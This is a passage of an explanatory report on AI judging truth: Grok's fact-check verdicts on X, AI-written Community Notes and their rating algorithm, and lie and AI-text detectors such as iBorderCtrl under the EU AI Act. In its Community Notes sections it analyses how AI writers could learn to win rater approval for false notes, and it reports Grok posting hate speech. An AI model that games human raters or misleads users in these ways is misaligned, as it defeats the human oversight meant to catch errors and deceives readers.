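The same small audience limits the harm from a typical wrong answer. That limit doesn't apply when somebody with a large following finds the answer useful, as in the Boston case, and a false verdict that embarrasses an opponent may be more useful to them than a dull, correct one. Readers also get little help checking a verdict. Only 30.4 per cent of answers in the 2026 sample named a source or gave a link, and most of the rest referred vaguely to reports or searches.

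A fast bot could do indirect harm if it drew people away from slower ways of checking posts. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who projected the trend in Community Notes from the three months before Grok's launch. Over the next three months, requests for notes, notes written, ratings and the number of contributors all fell below the projection. Three months is a short baseline, and other changes at X could have contributed. Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more questions to Grok were no more or less likely to receive a helpful note, but comparing posts would not show whether some volunteers had stopped writing notes altogether.

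Losing fact-checkers' work would also affect Grok's accuracy. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) examined a year of Grok replies that mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking organisation. It describes both accurate answers that cited Factnameh's work and failures to spot manipulated material. When no one has investigated a claim yet, Grok has no fact-check to cite. That may be why chatbots did well in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), which used false stories that NewsGuard had already documented, but did badly on images from wars that had just begun. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) analysed about 130,000 posts from one such war and found Grok's verdicts inconsistent.

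People ask chatbots about posts most often when the chatbots have the least information to draw on. On 28 February 2026, the first day of a new war with Iran, mentions of Grok on X rose to 1.8 million from a daily average of 1.27 million, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. On 5 March, while the fighting continued, Musk encouraged users to fact-check any post with Grok.

### Musk's influence over the verdicts

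Musk owns both Grok and X, where the bot fact-checks posts, including those of his critics and rivals. His company can change Grok's verdicts by retraining the model, choosing which sources it searches, or rewriting the instructions that accompany every question. When Grok posted hate speech in July 2025, the journalism institute Poynter reported that the bot's training, including how the company had told it to respond, had probably played a role. That month, Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* reported on Musk's attempts to change answers he disliked.

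So far these attempts have not made Grok's answers reliably match Musk's views. When the journalist Isaac Saul had it assess Musk's last 1,000 posts, it rated more than half of them false or misleading (Mediaite's *Elon Musk’s AI Bot Grok Finds Over Half of His Tweets*). Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, found that Grok still relied on Wikipedia and Reuters, which Musk has disparaged. Grok and Perplexity were also more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account. Earlier studies had found the same pattern among professional fact-checkers and ordinary raters.

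If an instruction changed Grok's verdict on one subject that accounts for 2 per cent of requests, averages like these would barely move, yet everyone who asked about that subject would get the answer the owner preferred. Community Notes is easier to inspect because X publishes the data and the scoring code. Wack and Warren could find the lines of code that stop X from showing notes that confirm a post. A company can also publish its instructions to a chatbot, but nobody can read the effects of training from a model the way they can read code.

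Outsiders can ask Grok the same politically sensitive questions every day and look for sudden changes after an update. They would need to keep the wording fixed and ask each question many times, because chatbots' answers sometimes change from day to day even without an update.

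## AI-written corrections that human raters must approve

Grok's verdicts appear on X without prior human approval. AI systems also write Community Notes, but X shows these only after human volunteers who usually disagree with each other have rated them helpful, which makes this a demanding form of human oversight.

### How ratings become a decision

The programme began in January 2021. People who enrol rate other people's notes, and those who rate well can earn the right to propose their own. By October 2025 almost 1.3 million people had enrolled and more than 280,000 had written at least one note, according to Indicator. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0.

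If X simply averaged the ratings, the larger political camp would decide. Its algorithm instead splits each rating into two parts:

rating = general helpfulness of the note + (viewpoint of the rater × slant of the note)

The software estimates these quantities from the pattern of ratings across many notes. Li and Bakker (2026) explain in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* that the viewpoint estimates closely match raters' politics, with negative numbers for left-leaning raters and positive numbers for right-leaning ones. Only a note's general helpfulness counts towards whether it is displayed.

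In an invented example, 80 left-leaning raters with a viewpoint of −1 and 20 right-leaning raters with a viewpoint of +1 rate two notes.

| | Left camp: helpful | Right camp: helpful | All raters: helpful | Slant | General helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 100% | 0% | 80% | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Note B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.7 |

For Note A, the formula gives 0.5 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for the left camp and 0.5 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for the right, which matches how each camp voted. If a note needs 0.6 to appear, X shows Note B, even though more people liked Note A.

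The algorithm also pulls every score towards zero, and only a large number of ratings can outweigh this. A simplified version divides the sum of the ratings by the number of ratings plus five. A note that five people rate, all as helpful, scores 0.5, while one with 50 such ratings scores 0.91. Notes that arrive late and attract few raters are therefore at a disadvantage, however good they are.

The score measures agreement between the camps. If both believe the same falsehood, a note that repeats it can score as high as Note B.

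### What changed in 2025

In July 2025 X announced that outside developers could build AI systems to propose Community Notes, and it admitted the first system on 2 September. Members of X's own Community Notes team describe the rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). AI writers receive lists of posts that users have requested notes on or questioned in other ways, for example by tagging Grok. Raters see a label on each AI-written note, and the same algorithm scores AI and human notes.

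A new AI writer must first pass three automatic checks on its latest 50 notes. At least 95 per cent of the notes must have working links, and at least 98 per cent must get past a filter for abuse. A model trained on past ratings must predict that raters would find enough of the notes helpful. None of these checks tests whether a note is true or whether the linked page supports it. The links in the draft note about the Boston crowd did not support its claim, and a check for working links could not have exposed this.

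After that, the number of notes an AI may submit depends on the success rate of its earlier ones. To calculate this rate, X subtracts the number of notes that raters rejected from the number it displayed, then divides by the number that received enough attention to count. A writer with a success rate of 10 per cent may submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20 per cent may submit 500. This discourages developers from mass-producing careless notes, but it also rewards them for giving raters what they like.

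In February 2026 X added Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts at a user's request. Contributors then rate the draft and suggest changes. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), the system determines whether a new version is a meaningful improvement, so contributors have less control over the wording than they do over notes they write themselves.

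### Three months with one AI writer

Li and Bakker, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built an AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post, a version of Grok searched the web and X for evidence. GPT-5-mini then decided whether the post needed a note. It declined 29 per cent of posts as unlikely to mislead anyone and another 7 per cent for lack of evidence. When it did write a note, software checked the length, the links and the predicted reaction of raters.

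The AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 people gave the two sets of notes 108,169 ratings.

X displayed 13 per cent of the AI's notes and 18 per cent of the human ones, so the AI did worse on the simplest measure. But X let AI writers work on a post only after enough users had flagged it, so on posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first. AI notes received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51 for human notes, and this lowered the AI's scores.

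Li and Bakker therefore compared the individual ratings. On a scale from 0 to 100, politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 10 points higher than the human notes. Left-leaning raters scored them 9.5 points higher, and right-leaning raters 1.2 points higher. In the two-camp formula, the gains on the left and right would raise general helpfulness by about 5 points. The paper says the advantage extends across the political spectrum. That is true of these three averages, but the paper's main statistical model predicts that raters well to the right (beyond about 0.55 on the viewpoint scale) preferred human notes.

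Another comparison used only people who had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post, which removes most differences between the audiences. They gave the two notes the same rating 71 per cent of the time, preferred the AI note 15.8 per cent of the time and preferred the human note 13.2 per cent of the time.

The AI did best on health claims and conspiracy theories, where reliable sources are plentiful. It had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. It also tended to correct jokes and opinions as if they were factual claims. Of the raters who complained about an AI note, 37 per cent said the post had not needed a note, compared with 26 per cent for human notes.

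The results apply to one carefully built AI writer, and other developers' systems may do worse. Raters also knew which notes came from an AI, so their attitude to AI may have raised or lowered the ratings.

### Why the published figures differ

Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, examined all the AI writers together for the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets. He used X's public data from September 2025 to March 2026. In that time 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, or 7.4 per cent of the total. X displayed 18.0 per cent of the AI notes and 8.9 per cent of the human notes, whereas Li and Bakker found a higher rate for human notes.

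The two studies compared the AI with different human notes. Li and Bakker counted only human notes on posts that their AI had also covered, and many users had already flagged those posts. Purnell counted every human note, including the 17.6 per cent that described a post as not misleading. X never displays those notes, and leaving them out raises the rate for human notes to about 11 per cent. Many of the remaining human notes warn about cryptocurrency scams, which AI writers rarely write about.

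Estimates of how many displayed notes come from AI vary even more, mainly because the share rose so quickly.

| Period | AI share of displayed notes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| September to early November 2025 | 5 to 10% a day, from eight accounts | CJR |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 13.9% | Purnell |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | 50.3%, from eight accounts | Indicator |
| June 2026 | 52%, from one writer | Miller and colleagues |

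Purnell's monthly figures agree well with the journalism review's. AI accounts wrote 2.6 per cent of notes in October and 3.7 per cent in November. If X displayed 8.9 per cent of human notes in both months, AI produced about 5 per cent of the displayed notes in October and about 7 per cent in November. The same calculation gives about 20 per cent for February.

The two analyses seem to disagree about the quality of AI notes. CJR reported that human voters judged them helpful just as often as human notes. Purnell looked only at notes that raters had clearly accepted or rejected, and found that they accepted 88.8 per cent of the AI notes and 68.5 per cent of the human ones. The gap is much smaller for individual ratings, with 66.0 per cent "helpful" for AI notes and 62.8 per cent for human notes. The findings are compatible if CJR compared ratings rather than final decisions. CJR also had only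 about two months of data, from a time when AI writers were producing few notes.

### Whether raters reward accuracy

Neither Purnell nor Li and Bakker checked whether the notes were true. The closest evidence is the reasons raters gave for their ratings. In Purnell's data, raters who found a note unhelpful called it incorrect 31.9 per cent of the time if AI wrote it and 31.6 per cent if a human did. Since raters found AI notes unhelpful slightly less often, they called notes incorrect in about 10 per cent of all ratings of AI notes and 11 per cent of those of human notes. That difference is too small to explain why X displayed AI notes twice as often.

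Raters credited the AI notes with better sources and complained less about opinion and argumentative language in them. These preferences are reasonable, since good sources make a note more likely to be true as well as more convincing. In Li and Bakker's sample, the AI cited outlets with somewhat better records for factual reporting. But raters can trust a note because it links to a reputable outlet, without opening the link.

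Developers may improve their systems' ability to win approval faster than they improve accuracy. Suppose that an AI writes 1,000 notes, 50 of them false, and that raters approve 20 per cent of the true notes but only 10 per cent of the false ones. X then displays 190 true notes and 5 false ones, so 2.6 per cent of the displayed notes are false. If the AI learns to write false notes that are as convincing as true ones, raters approve 10 of them, and the share rises to 5 per cent. That is the same share as before rating, so the raters no longer improve accuracy, even though the overall approval rate has gone up.

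Some evidence suggests that raters catch errors. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines that found 97 per cent of them entirely accurate, but it covered only one subject and was done before X allowed AI writers. CJR found one AI note stating that Donald Trump's presidency had ended in January 2021 and another calling him a "private citizen" during his second term. Raters kept both from appearing. They never approved the Boston draft either, but it still spread.

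Raters might also work together to get a bad note approved. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) describes simulations in which small coordinated groups could influence which notes appeared, but simulations can't show how often anyone attempts this.

AI writers may do worst with images and video. Purnell found that they alleged manipulated media in 39 per cent of their notes, compared with 13 per cent of human notes. He takes this as a sign that AI has a natural advantage in detecting it, but a high rate of allegations does not show that they are correct. Li and Bakker's AI gained little or nothing with raters on posts about AI-generated content, and most of the errors Full Fact recorded before publishing its fact-checks involved images or video.

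Raters who use AI to check an AI-written note may also find that it repeats the note's errors. X's own writer drafts its notes with two versions of Grok, and Li and Bakker's system relied on Grok for research. Some human authors use Grok too, and 2.6 per cent of the human notes in Li and Bakker's sample cited one of its answers. If Grok has misunderstood a claim, a rater who asks it about the note may get the same mistake.

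### Notes that never get a decision

Most notes never reach the public. CJR found that well over three quarters of the notes written since September 2025 were still "unrated", and Purnell found that 71.5 per cent of AI notes and 79.5 per cent of human notes were in X's "Needs More Ratings" category. Both terms are misleading, since many of these notes have plenty of ratings but the algorithm has blocked them because their support came mostly from one political side.

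Of the 22,499 undecided AI notes in Purnell's breakdown, 15,459, or more than two thirds, had divided the raters. He classes only the other 7,040 as short of ratings, although in his summary he attributes most undecided notes to a shortage. A shortage may be more common among notes in general. Miller and colleagues report that 54 per cent of all undecided notes in June 2026 had fewer than ten ratings, and ten is in effect the minimum for display.

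Purnell estimates that X would have displayed another 6,193 AI notes if they had received enough ratings. He applies the acceptance rate of about 89 per cent to the 7,040 notes that lacked ratings, but that rate excludes every note that divided the raters. If those notes count as failures, X displayed only 26 per cent of the AI notes that had received enough attention, and more ratings would add about 1,800 notes. Even that estimate may be too high, because a post that attracts few raters may not need a correction.

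### Volume and the volunteers

So far, AI notes have required less volunteer time per displayed note than human notes. Purnell calculates that raters supplied 304 ratings for every AI note that X displayed, and 908 for every human one. At his assumed minute and a half per rating, that is about 8 hours of volunteer work per displayed AI note and 23 per displayed human note. The AI figure includes much wasted effort, because raters marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times, or about 6,900 hours of work.

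X's own AI, the Community Writer, further reduces the burden on raters by deleting notes that get poor early ratings. In June 2026 it used 22 per cent of ratings and produced 52 per cent of displayed notes, so a single source now writes most of the corrections the public sees. Purnell had worried that a few unknown operators could give the notes a consistent slant. The largest operator is X itself, although X has published the writer's code and gives it no special access to posts or votes.

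It is less clear whether AI is driving out human authors. Purnell found that people wrote about 60,000 notes in September 2025 and 69,000 in February 2026, so they did not stop when AI writers arrived. His March count is lower, at 54,000, because he downloaded the data on the 23rd. Miller and colleagues also describe AI notes as adding to human work, and report that X displayed 86 per cent more notes a day in September 2026 than a year earlier.

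Their figures could also mean that X now displays fewer notes written by people. For every 100 human notes it used to display each day, it now displays 186 notes from all authors. If the Community Writer still produces 52 per cent of those, people write at most 89, at least 11 per cent fewer than before. People may be submitting as many notes as before, with X displaying AI notes on the same posts instead, but volunteers whose notes seldom appear may eventually stop writing them.

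### What professional fact-checkers think

For *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, Bozkurt, Mosleh and Margetts (2026) interviewed 29 professional fact-checkers whose organisations work in 41 countries. One called Community Notes "a good idea that has been badly implemented". Many liked its reach and used it to see which claims were spreading, but thought notes appeared too slowly and worked poorly on contentious subjects.

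They were open to AI that drafts notes, summarises evidence or finds earlier fact-checks. They worried about invented sources, mistakes stated confidently and systems that misread local politics or language. They wanted people to supervise whatever the AI wrote. Bozkurt and colleagues propose that AI sort the claims, volunteers handle the simple ones, and professionals investigate those that are complex or could do serious harm.

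The interviews took place between May and September 2025, so most of these views concern a plan rather than notes the fact-checkers had seen. Fact-checkers also have a stake in the matter, because Meta has replaced its American fact-checking partnerships with a similar system. Still, the AI writers depend on professional work. In Li and Bakker's sample, 3.9 per cent of AI notes cited the fact-checking site Snopes, compared with 0.7 per cent of human notes. On contentious subjects, AI may help more than the fact-checkers expected. Purnell found that X displayed 15.8 per cent of AI notes about politics and 5.7 per cent of human ones, though it still did not display most of the AI notes.

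### Whether Grok drove volunteers away

The fact-checkers also doubted that unpaid contributors would keep contributing. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford share this concern in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). They cite Zhou and Hou's finding that participation fell after Grok joined conversations in March 2025, and suggest that Grok gave users a competing way to check posts.

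According to Indicator, note requests, notes, ratings and contributors all fell short of Zhou and Hou's projection by more than chance is likely to explain. That does not show that Grok was the cause, because the projection assumes that the trend of the three months before the launch would otherwise have continued.

That assumption is doubtful here because the baseline includes Trump's return to office in January 2025, when political arguments on X were probably unusually intense. Suppose that contributors wrote 1,000 notes a day in the first month, 1,100 in the second and 1,200 in the third because of the news. A straight line predicts an average of 1,400 over the next three months. If the number stays at 1,200, it is 14 per cent below the projection, even though no contributors have left.

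The four declines are also connected, so they aren't four separate pieces of evidence. When there are fewer requests, contributors have fewer posts to write about, and when they write fewer notes, there is less to rate. Renault and colleagues also noticed a substantial drop in proposed notes, but it happened at the same time, so the same events could explain it.

A better test would compare notes on different topics. People often ask Grok about political claims, but probably seldom about the scam websites that many notes warn about. If the number of political notes fell after the launch while the number of scam warnings held steady, Grok would be a more likely cause, though a quieter political season could produce the same pattern. Researchers could separate the two explanations more convincingly if X had first introduced Grok's replies to randomly chosen users.

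## Software that judges whether a person is lying or cheating

Grok and the AI writers on X assess claims that people can often check against public records. Other software judges whether the person making a claim is honest, based on their word choice, facial movements or the style of their essay. If it flags an honest person, they may have little evidence to offer in their defence, because nobody keeps a record of what they were thinking.

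### An experiment on accusations

People are poor at telling lies from the truth, and perhaps for that reason they seldom accuse anyone of lying. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues tested whether software would change that. They first asked 986 people online to describe something they planned to do the following weekend. Each person then wrote a false statement claiming another participant's plan as their own, and earned £2 if a later reader believed it. One participant who really was building a computer listed the parts, and another pretended to be building one for a side job in architectural graphics. After the team removed unsuitable answers, 1,536 statements remained, half of them false.

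The team used these statements to train a classifier based on BERT, a Google language model much older and smaller than those behind today's chatbots. They trained it on four fifths of the statements, tested it on the rest, and repeated this until it had judged every statement. The classifier was right 66.86 per cent of the time.

In May 2023, 2,040 other people acted as judges. Each read one of 510 statements drawn from the collection and earned £0.50 for judging it correctly. They knew that half of the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the statement's author a bonus. The team randomly assigned 510 judges to each of four conditions. The last two columns below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

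| Condition | Who saw the software's verdict | Authors accused | Liars accused (of 255) | Honest authors accused (of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nobody, and judges did not know it existed | 19.22% | 40 | 58 |
| Blocked | Nobody, though judges could ask for it | 23.14% | 55 | 63 |
| Forced | Everyone | 30.39% | 94 | 61 |
| Choice | Judges who paid £0.05 for it | 31.76% | 83 | 79 |

Judges without the software accused fewer than one author in five, although half of the statements were lies. They accused more honest authors than liars and were right 46.47 per cent of the time, about as good as guessing.

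Showing all judges the verdict led them to accuse 54 more liars than in the baseline and only three more honest authors. When judges could choose whether to see it, they accused 43 more liars and 21 more honest authors than in the baseline, and their overall accuracy (50.78 per cent) was no better than chance. The difference in wrong accusations between judges who were all shown the verdict (61) and those who could choose (79) could also be due to chance, so this is only weak evidence that giving people the choice led to worse accusations.

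### Why people followed the verdict

About 31 per cent of the judges in the choice condition paid for the software's verdict, and most of them followed it. When the software classified a statement as a lie, 84.91 per cent of the judges who had paid accused the author, compared with 40.18 per cent of judges in the forced condition.

Judges who asked for a lie detector's verdict and received it accused 58.13 per cent of authors. Any tendency for suspicious people to consult a lie detector more often is far too small to explain that rate. In the blocked condition, judges who asked for a verdict but never received one accused 28.05 per cent of authors, compared with 20.81 per cent among judges who had not asked, and this difference was not statistically significant.

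Von Schenk and colleagues infer that judges in the forced condition who would not have asked for the verdict ignored it. Their figures fit this well. Suppose 31 per cent of the judges in that condition behaved like those who paid, and the others made accusations about 20 per cent of the time, whatever the software's verdict. Then about 40 per cent of judges would make an accusation after a "lie" verdict and 15 per cent after a "truth" verdict. The actual figures were 40 and 13 per cent.

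According to the paper, the accusation rate was high among those who asked for a verdict because a lie detector lets them shift accountability to the machine. Someone who wrongly calls a colleague a liar normally faces embarrassment or a damaged friendship, but can now blame the software. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure it. The judges were strangers to the people they judged and had little to answer for even without the software. How guilty they expected to feel about a wrong accusation did not predict whether they asked for a verdict.

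Judges asked for the software's verdict more often if they thought that it was better than the average person or than themselves, or that it made few false accusations. So they may simply have wanted to get the answer right and earn the £0.50. Paying for the verdict may also have made them more willing to use it, and the paper suggests that a free tool might attract more users who follow it less. To test whether people accuse more because they can shift the blame to the software, researchers could make some accusers justify themselves to the person they accuse. If the software increased accusations most in that group, blame-shifting would be a likely reason.

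Following the software was reasonable in this experiment because 63 per cent of its flags were correct, but the judges didn't know this figure. Their instructions described the software as "state-of-the-art" and it gave no measure of confidence with its verdict, so they had to guess how far to trust it.

### When lies are rare

The 63 per cent depends on half of the statements being lies, which is unlikely to be true of job applications, insurance claims or conversations at a border. In a supplement to the paper, von Schenk and colleagues give the counts needed to work out what would happen elsewhere. The classifier caught 206 of the 255 lies (80.78 per cent) and wrongly flagged 120 of the 255 true statements (47.06 per cent). The share of its flags that are correct, or positive predictive value, is

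catch rate × base rate / (catch rate × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The table applies this to 1,000 statements.

| Lies among 1,000 statements | Lies flagged | True statements flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 404 | 235 | 63% |
| 100 | 81 | 424 | 16% |
| 20 | 16 | 461 | 3% |

The classifier is only about 1.7 times as likely to flag a lie as a true statement, so a flag should change a reader's opinion very little. If 2 per cent of people are lying, a flagged person has about a 3.4 per cent chance of lying. Overall accuracy also falls from 67 to about 54 per cent, compared with 98 per cent for someone who believed everybody, because nearly all the statements are now true and the classifier does poorly on true statements.

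The judges who paid for a verdict acted on about 85 per cent of the "lie" verdicts. If users did the same where only 2 per cent of statements were lies, they would accuse about 390 honest people and 14 liars in every 1,000 people. They might well become more sceptical after a few embarrassing mistakes, but only if they found out about them.

These calculations assume that the error rates stay the same when lies become rarer, which they may not. Practised liars could be harder to catch than people inventing weekend plans for £2, and honest people might write differently when they have something to lose. A developer can also make the software flag fewer statements, which reduces the number of honest people wrongly flagged but misses more liars. For half of the classifier's flags to be correct when 2 per cent of statements are lies, its false positive rate would have to fall from 47 to about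 1.6 per cent while it still caught the same share of lies.

None of the rival systems in the supplement came close to this. Nine similar models, which another team had tested on different texts, were right 65 to 72 per cent of the time. A robot that measured people's pupils while they described playing cards was right 71 per cent of the time. Current language models may do better than BERT, but a developer would have to show both that they beat human judges and that they rarely flag honest people.

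### An avatar that interviews travellers

Governments began trying to detect lies by machine long before AI was good at language. *The politics of deceptive borders* (Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, 2019) describes how the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's welfare system, spent three years and £2.4 million testing voice analysis before concluding that it was not useful. The paper also cites a review of 158 supposed signs of lying, such as gestures and changes of voice, which found most of them unreliable.

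The European Union spent about €4.5 million on iBorderCtrl, a research project that ran until August 2019 and included a lie detector for travellers from outside the EU. The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers* (2019) describes how it worked. Before the journey, a traveller logged on to a website and uploaded a picture of their passport. An animated border guard then asked questions, such as the purpose of the trip, while software analysed the traveller's face through the webcam. At the border, a real guard scanned a code from the interview and saw a score out of 100 on a tablet.

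The software looked for tiny facial movements that its developers, at Manchester Metropolitan University, called "biomarkers of deceit". It turned each second of video into 38 numbers for features such as left-eye blinks, reddening of the face and the person's gender. An artificial neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, then classified each set of numbers as truthful or deceptive. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik question whether the camera was fast enough. Some of these movements last only a twenty-fifth of a second, and researchers usually film them at about 200 frames a second. The project used 30, so the briefest movements would appear in only one or two frames.

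### A test on 32 people

The developers tested the detector on 32 participants who played travellers. Those playing liars had false identities and packed a suitcase with a forbidden item, such as soap powder in place of drugs. Twenty-two participants were white Europeans and ten had an Asian or Arabic background, so the sample did not represent the people who cross Europe's borders.

The software's reported accuracy was 73.66 per cent for detecting deception and 75.55 per cent for recognising honesty. These figures come from nine rounds in which the developers trained the network on 30 people and tested it on the other two, one honest and one lying. The software was right only 10 per cent of the time for one liar and every time for five others. With only nine liars and so much variation between them, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for detecting deception runs from 47 to 100 per cent,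 which includes the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

In another test, the developers trained the network on some recordings of the same people they then tested it on, and it was right about 95 per cent of the time. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik rightly reject this as a measure of lie detection. The network may have learned how those particular people look when they lie or tell the truth, which would not help it judge a traveller it has never seen.

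Even if the main figures are correct, the software would perform poorly in mass screening. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 travellers lie. The software would flag about 37 of them, along with 232 of the 950 honest travellers, so fewer than one flag in seven would be correct. Almost a quarter of honest travellers would be sent for further questions, although the system was intended to speed up border crossings. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik calculate that at least a quarter of all travellers would have to be lying for half of the flags to be correct.

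### What happened at the border

An Intercept reporter tried the system before crossing from Serbia into Hungary in 2019. She answered all 16 questions honestly, but the software classed four of her answers as lies and gave her a score of 48. A Hungarian police officer told her that the system recommended further checks, though nobody carried them out.

One reporter's result cannot establish an error rate, but it is close to what would be expected from the laboratory test. If the software wrongly flags about 24 per cent of an honest person's answers, it will flag about four in 16. If errors on different answers were independent, an honest traveller would have about a 1 per cent chance of giving all 16 answers without being flagged.

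The reporter saw her result only because she filed a request under European privacy law. Travellers did not normally see theirs, so few could have complained about a mistake. Guards were also unlikely to notice many mistakes. If a guard questioned a flagged traveller and found nothing, the traveller might have been honest or might have lied successfully, and the score would not help the guard tell which.

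Official accounts of the trials are hard to reconcile. In its answer to a *Parliamentary question* (2020), the European Commission said that, according to the project, the trials mentioned in the media had involved only project staff. It added that the project had never planned to pilot a working system. But CORDIS's *Intelligent Portable Border Control System*, a closing report on the EU's research website, describes "extensive piloting tests" in Hungary, Latvia and Greece, with border guards taking part. It calls the results of some components promising but gives no accuracy figure for the lie detector.

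The Commission also said that anyone wanting to use the technology would first have to assess it carefully. According to the blog post *EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021), the company leading the project had already presented its results to Frontex, the EU's border agency. The post's evidence is a project document in which Patrick Breyer, a member of the European Parliament, had made the blacked-out text legible. The presentation suggests that the company was interested in more than research, though it does not prove that Frontex planned to use the detector. According to the project's own website, quoted in Techdirt's *EU funded automated deception detection border security project concludes* (2023), the lie detector "poses various risks with regard to fundamental rights" and could not be completely accurate. Four years after the trials, the public still could not see details of the research.

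### Lie detectors under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes lie detectors at borders and in police interviews as high-risk rather than banning them, so the human oversight duties due to apply from December 2027 will cover them. *Migration, asylum and border control management*, Commission guidance from the AI Act Service Desk, uses the example of software that analyses a traveller's words and behaviour during an interview and gives the officer a "credibility indicator". The iBorderCtrl detector would almost certainly count as high-risk. The Service Desk also lists police software that analyses facial micro-expressions to judge whether a suspect's answers are credible.

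This classification does not endorse border lie detectors, which the Act's preamble covers only "insofar as their use is permitted" under other European and national law. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the European Commission also doubts that systems can reliably infer emotions or intentions from people's bodies. It notes that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and that even one person does not always express them the same way.

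Requiring human oversight is a poor remedy for such doubts. A doctor who distrusts an AI diagnosis can order a test, but a guard who distrusts a lie detector has no better way to detect lies and can only investigate the facts. One question in the laboratory test was whether the traveller's suitcase contained forbidden items, which a guard could check by opening it. There may be no similar way to check whether a traveller intends to go home after a holiday.

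The limits of the high-risk category also leave some room for the same errors. The AI Act Service Desk generally excludes police software that transcribes an interview and marks changes in tone without drawing conclusions about truthfulness, although such software might count as emotion recognition, which is also high-risk. An officer who sees that a suspect's voice rose during one answer may still make the unreliable inference that the suspect was lying, even though the software did not.

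Software that detects lies from text alone could more easily fall outside the Act's rules. The Act defines emotion recognition as using biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and a written statement contains neither. Its rules on lie detectors concern police, border and similar authorities. A company that used a classifier like von Schenk's to check what its suppliers wrote during negotiations might therefore fall outside both sets of rules. Von Schenk's paper names such negotiations as a likely early use.

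### Essays that look as if a machine wrote them

Universities have a related problem with students who hand in a chatbot's work as their own. An AI-text detector scores an essay on how closely it resembles a language model's output. One method uses another language model to calculate how predictable each word is, given the words before it. Chatbots tend to choose predictable words, so a very predictable essay gets a high score. Students who rely on common words and standard phrases may also write predictably, and those writing in a second language have particular reason to rely on them.

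An ordinary plagiarism checker shows the passage that the student appears to have copied, so the student and the lecturer can both read it and argue about it. An AI-text detector has no original to show, because the chatbot may never have produced the same text for anyone else. Neither the student nor the lecturer can look up a source to confirm or refute the detector's score.

A low false positive rate is important, but a detector that has one can still put many honest students under suspicion. Suppose that a university receives 50,000 essays a year, that chatbots wrote 5,000 of them, and that a detector catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 4,000 essays correctly and 450 wrongly, so about 90 per cent of its flags would be right. If chatbots wrote only 500 of the essays, it would flag 400 correctly and 495 wrongly, so more than half of its flags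 would be wrong. A lecturer who sees one flagged essay cannot easily tell which case is closer to the truth.

The risk also builds up over a degree. An honest student who submits 40 essays has a 33 per cent chance of at least one false flag, if each essay carries an independent 1 per cent risk. But if the detector reacts to a student's style, the false flags would fall repeatedly on a few students, and most would never get one. A disciplinary panel might take the repeated flags as proof of habitual cheating, although they all result from the same way of writing.

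An average false positive rate would hide this. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of essays by nine tenths of the students and 5.5 per cent of essays by the remaining tenth. The average is still 1 per cent, but students in the smaller group are 11 times as likely to face a false accusation. To find such differences, a university could run the detector on essays students wrote by hand under supervision, and calculate the rate separately for those writing in a second language.

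European law may give students less protection when an AI-text detector checks their homework than when software monitors them during an exam. The AI Act Service Desk's *Education and vocational training* classes software that watches for cheating during tests as high-risk, but not software that checks homework for plagiarism against a database. Its reasons are that students do homework unsupervised and that the software does not monitor them live. The guidance does not mention AI-text detectors, which do not compare essays with a database, but the same reasons seem to apply to them.

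### A score as a reason to ask

A university could still use a detector if it treated a high score only as a reason to look further. The lecturer might ask for drafts and notes, check the document's editing history, or have the student explain the essay's argument. If nothing besides the score suggested cheating, the university would drop the case. After a face-recognition match, Detroit's police must meet a similar standard before seeking an arrest warrant.

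This would let some cheats escape, because a careful student can use a chatbot and leave no other trace. If an inquiry into the 4,450 flagged essays from the first example found convincing evidence against 60 per cent of the students who cheated and 5 per cent of those who did not, the university would punish 2,400 cheats and about 22 honest students. Punishing every flagged student would catch 1,600 more cheats but wrong about 430 more honest students. The inquiry seems clearly better if the penalty is expulsion, but the choice is less obvious if students are only asked to rewrite the essay.

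The inquiry would also burden the 450 honest students, who would all have to answer questions about work they had done themselves. The university could add to the harm by treating missing drafts as evidence of guilt, much as Robodebt treated missing payslips. A student who wrote an essay in one sitting may have no drafts to show.

It also matters whether a person suspects cheating before the software is used. The AI Act Service Desk describes an online exam in which a human supervisor notices odd behaviour and then uses AI to confirm or reject the suspicion. The desk treats this use as exempt from the high-risk category, because the AI only improves on a judgement that a person has already made. This order makes some statistical sense, because students whom a good supervisor suspects are more likely than others to be cheating. With the error rates of von Schenk's classifier, a flag would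 be right 63 per cent of the time if half of the suspected students were cheating, but 3 per cent of the time if the software screened everyone and one student in 50 was cheating.

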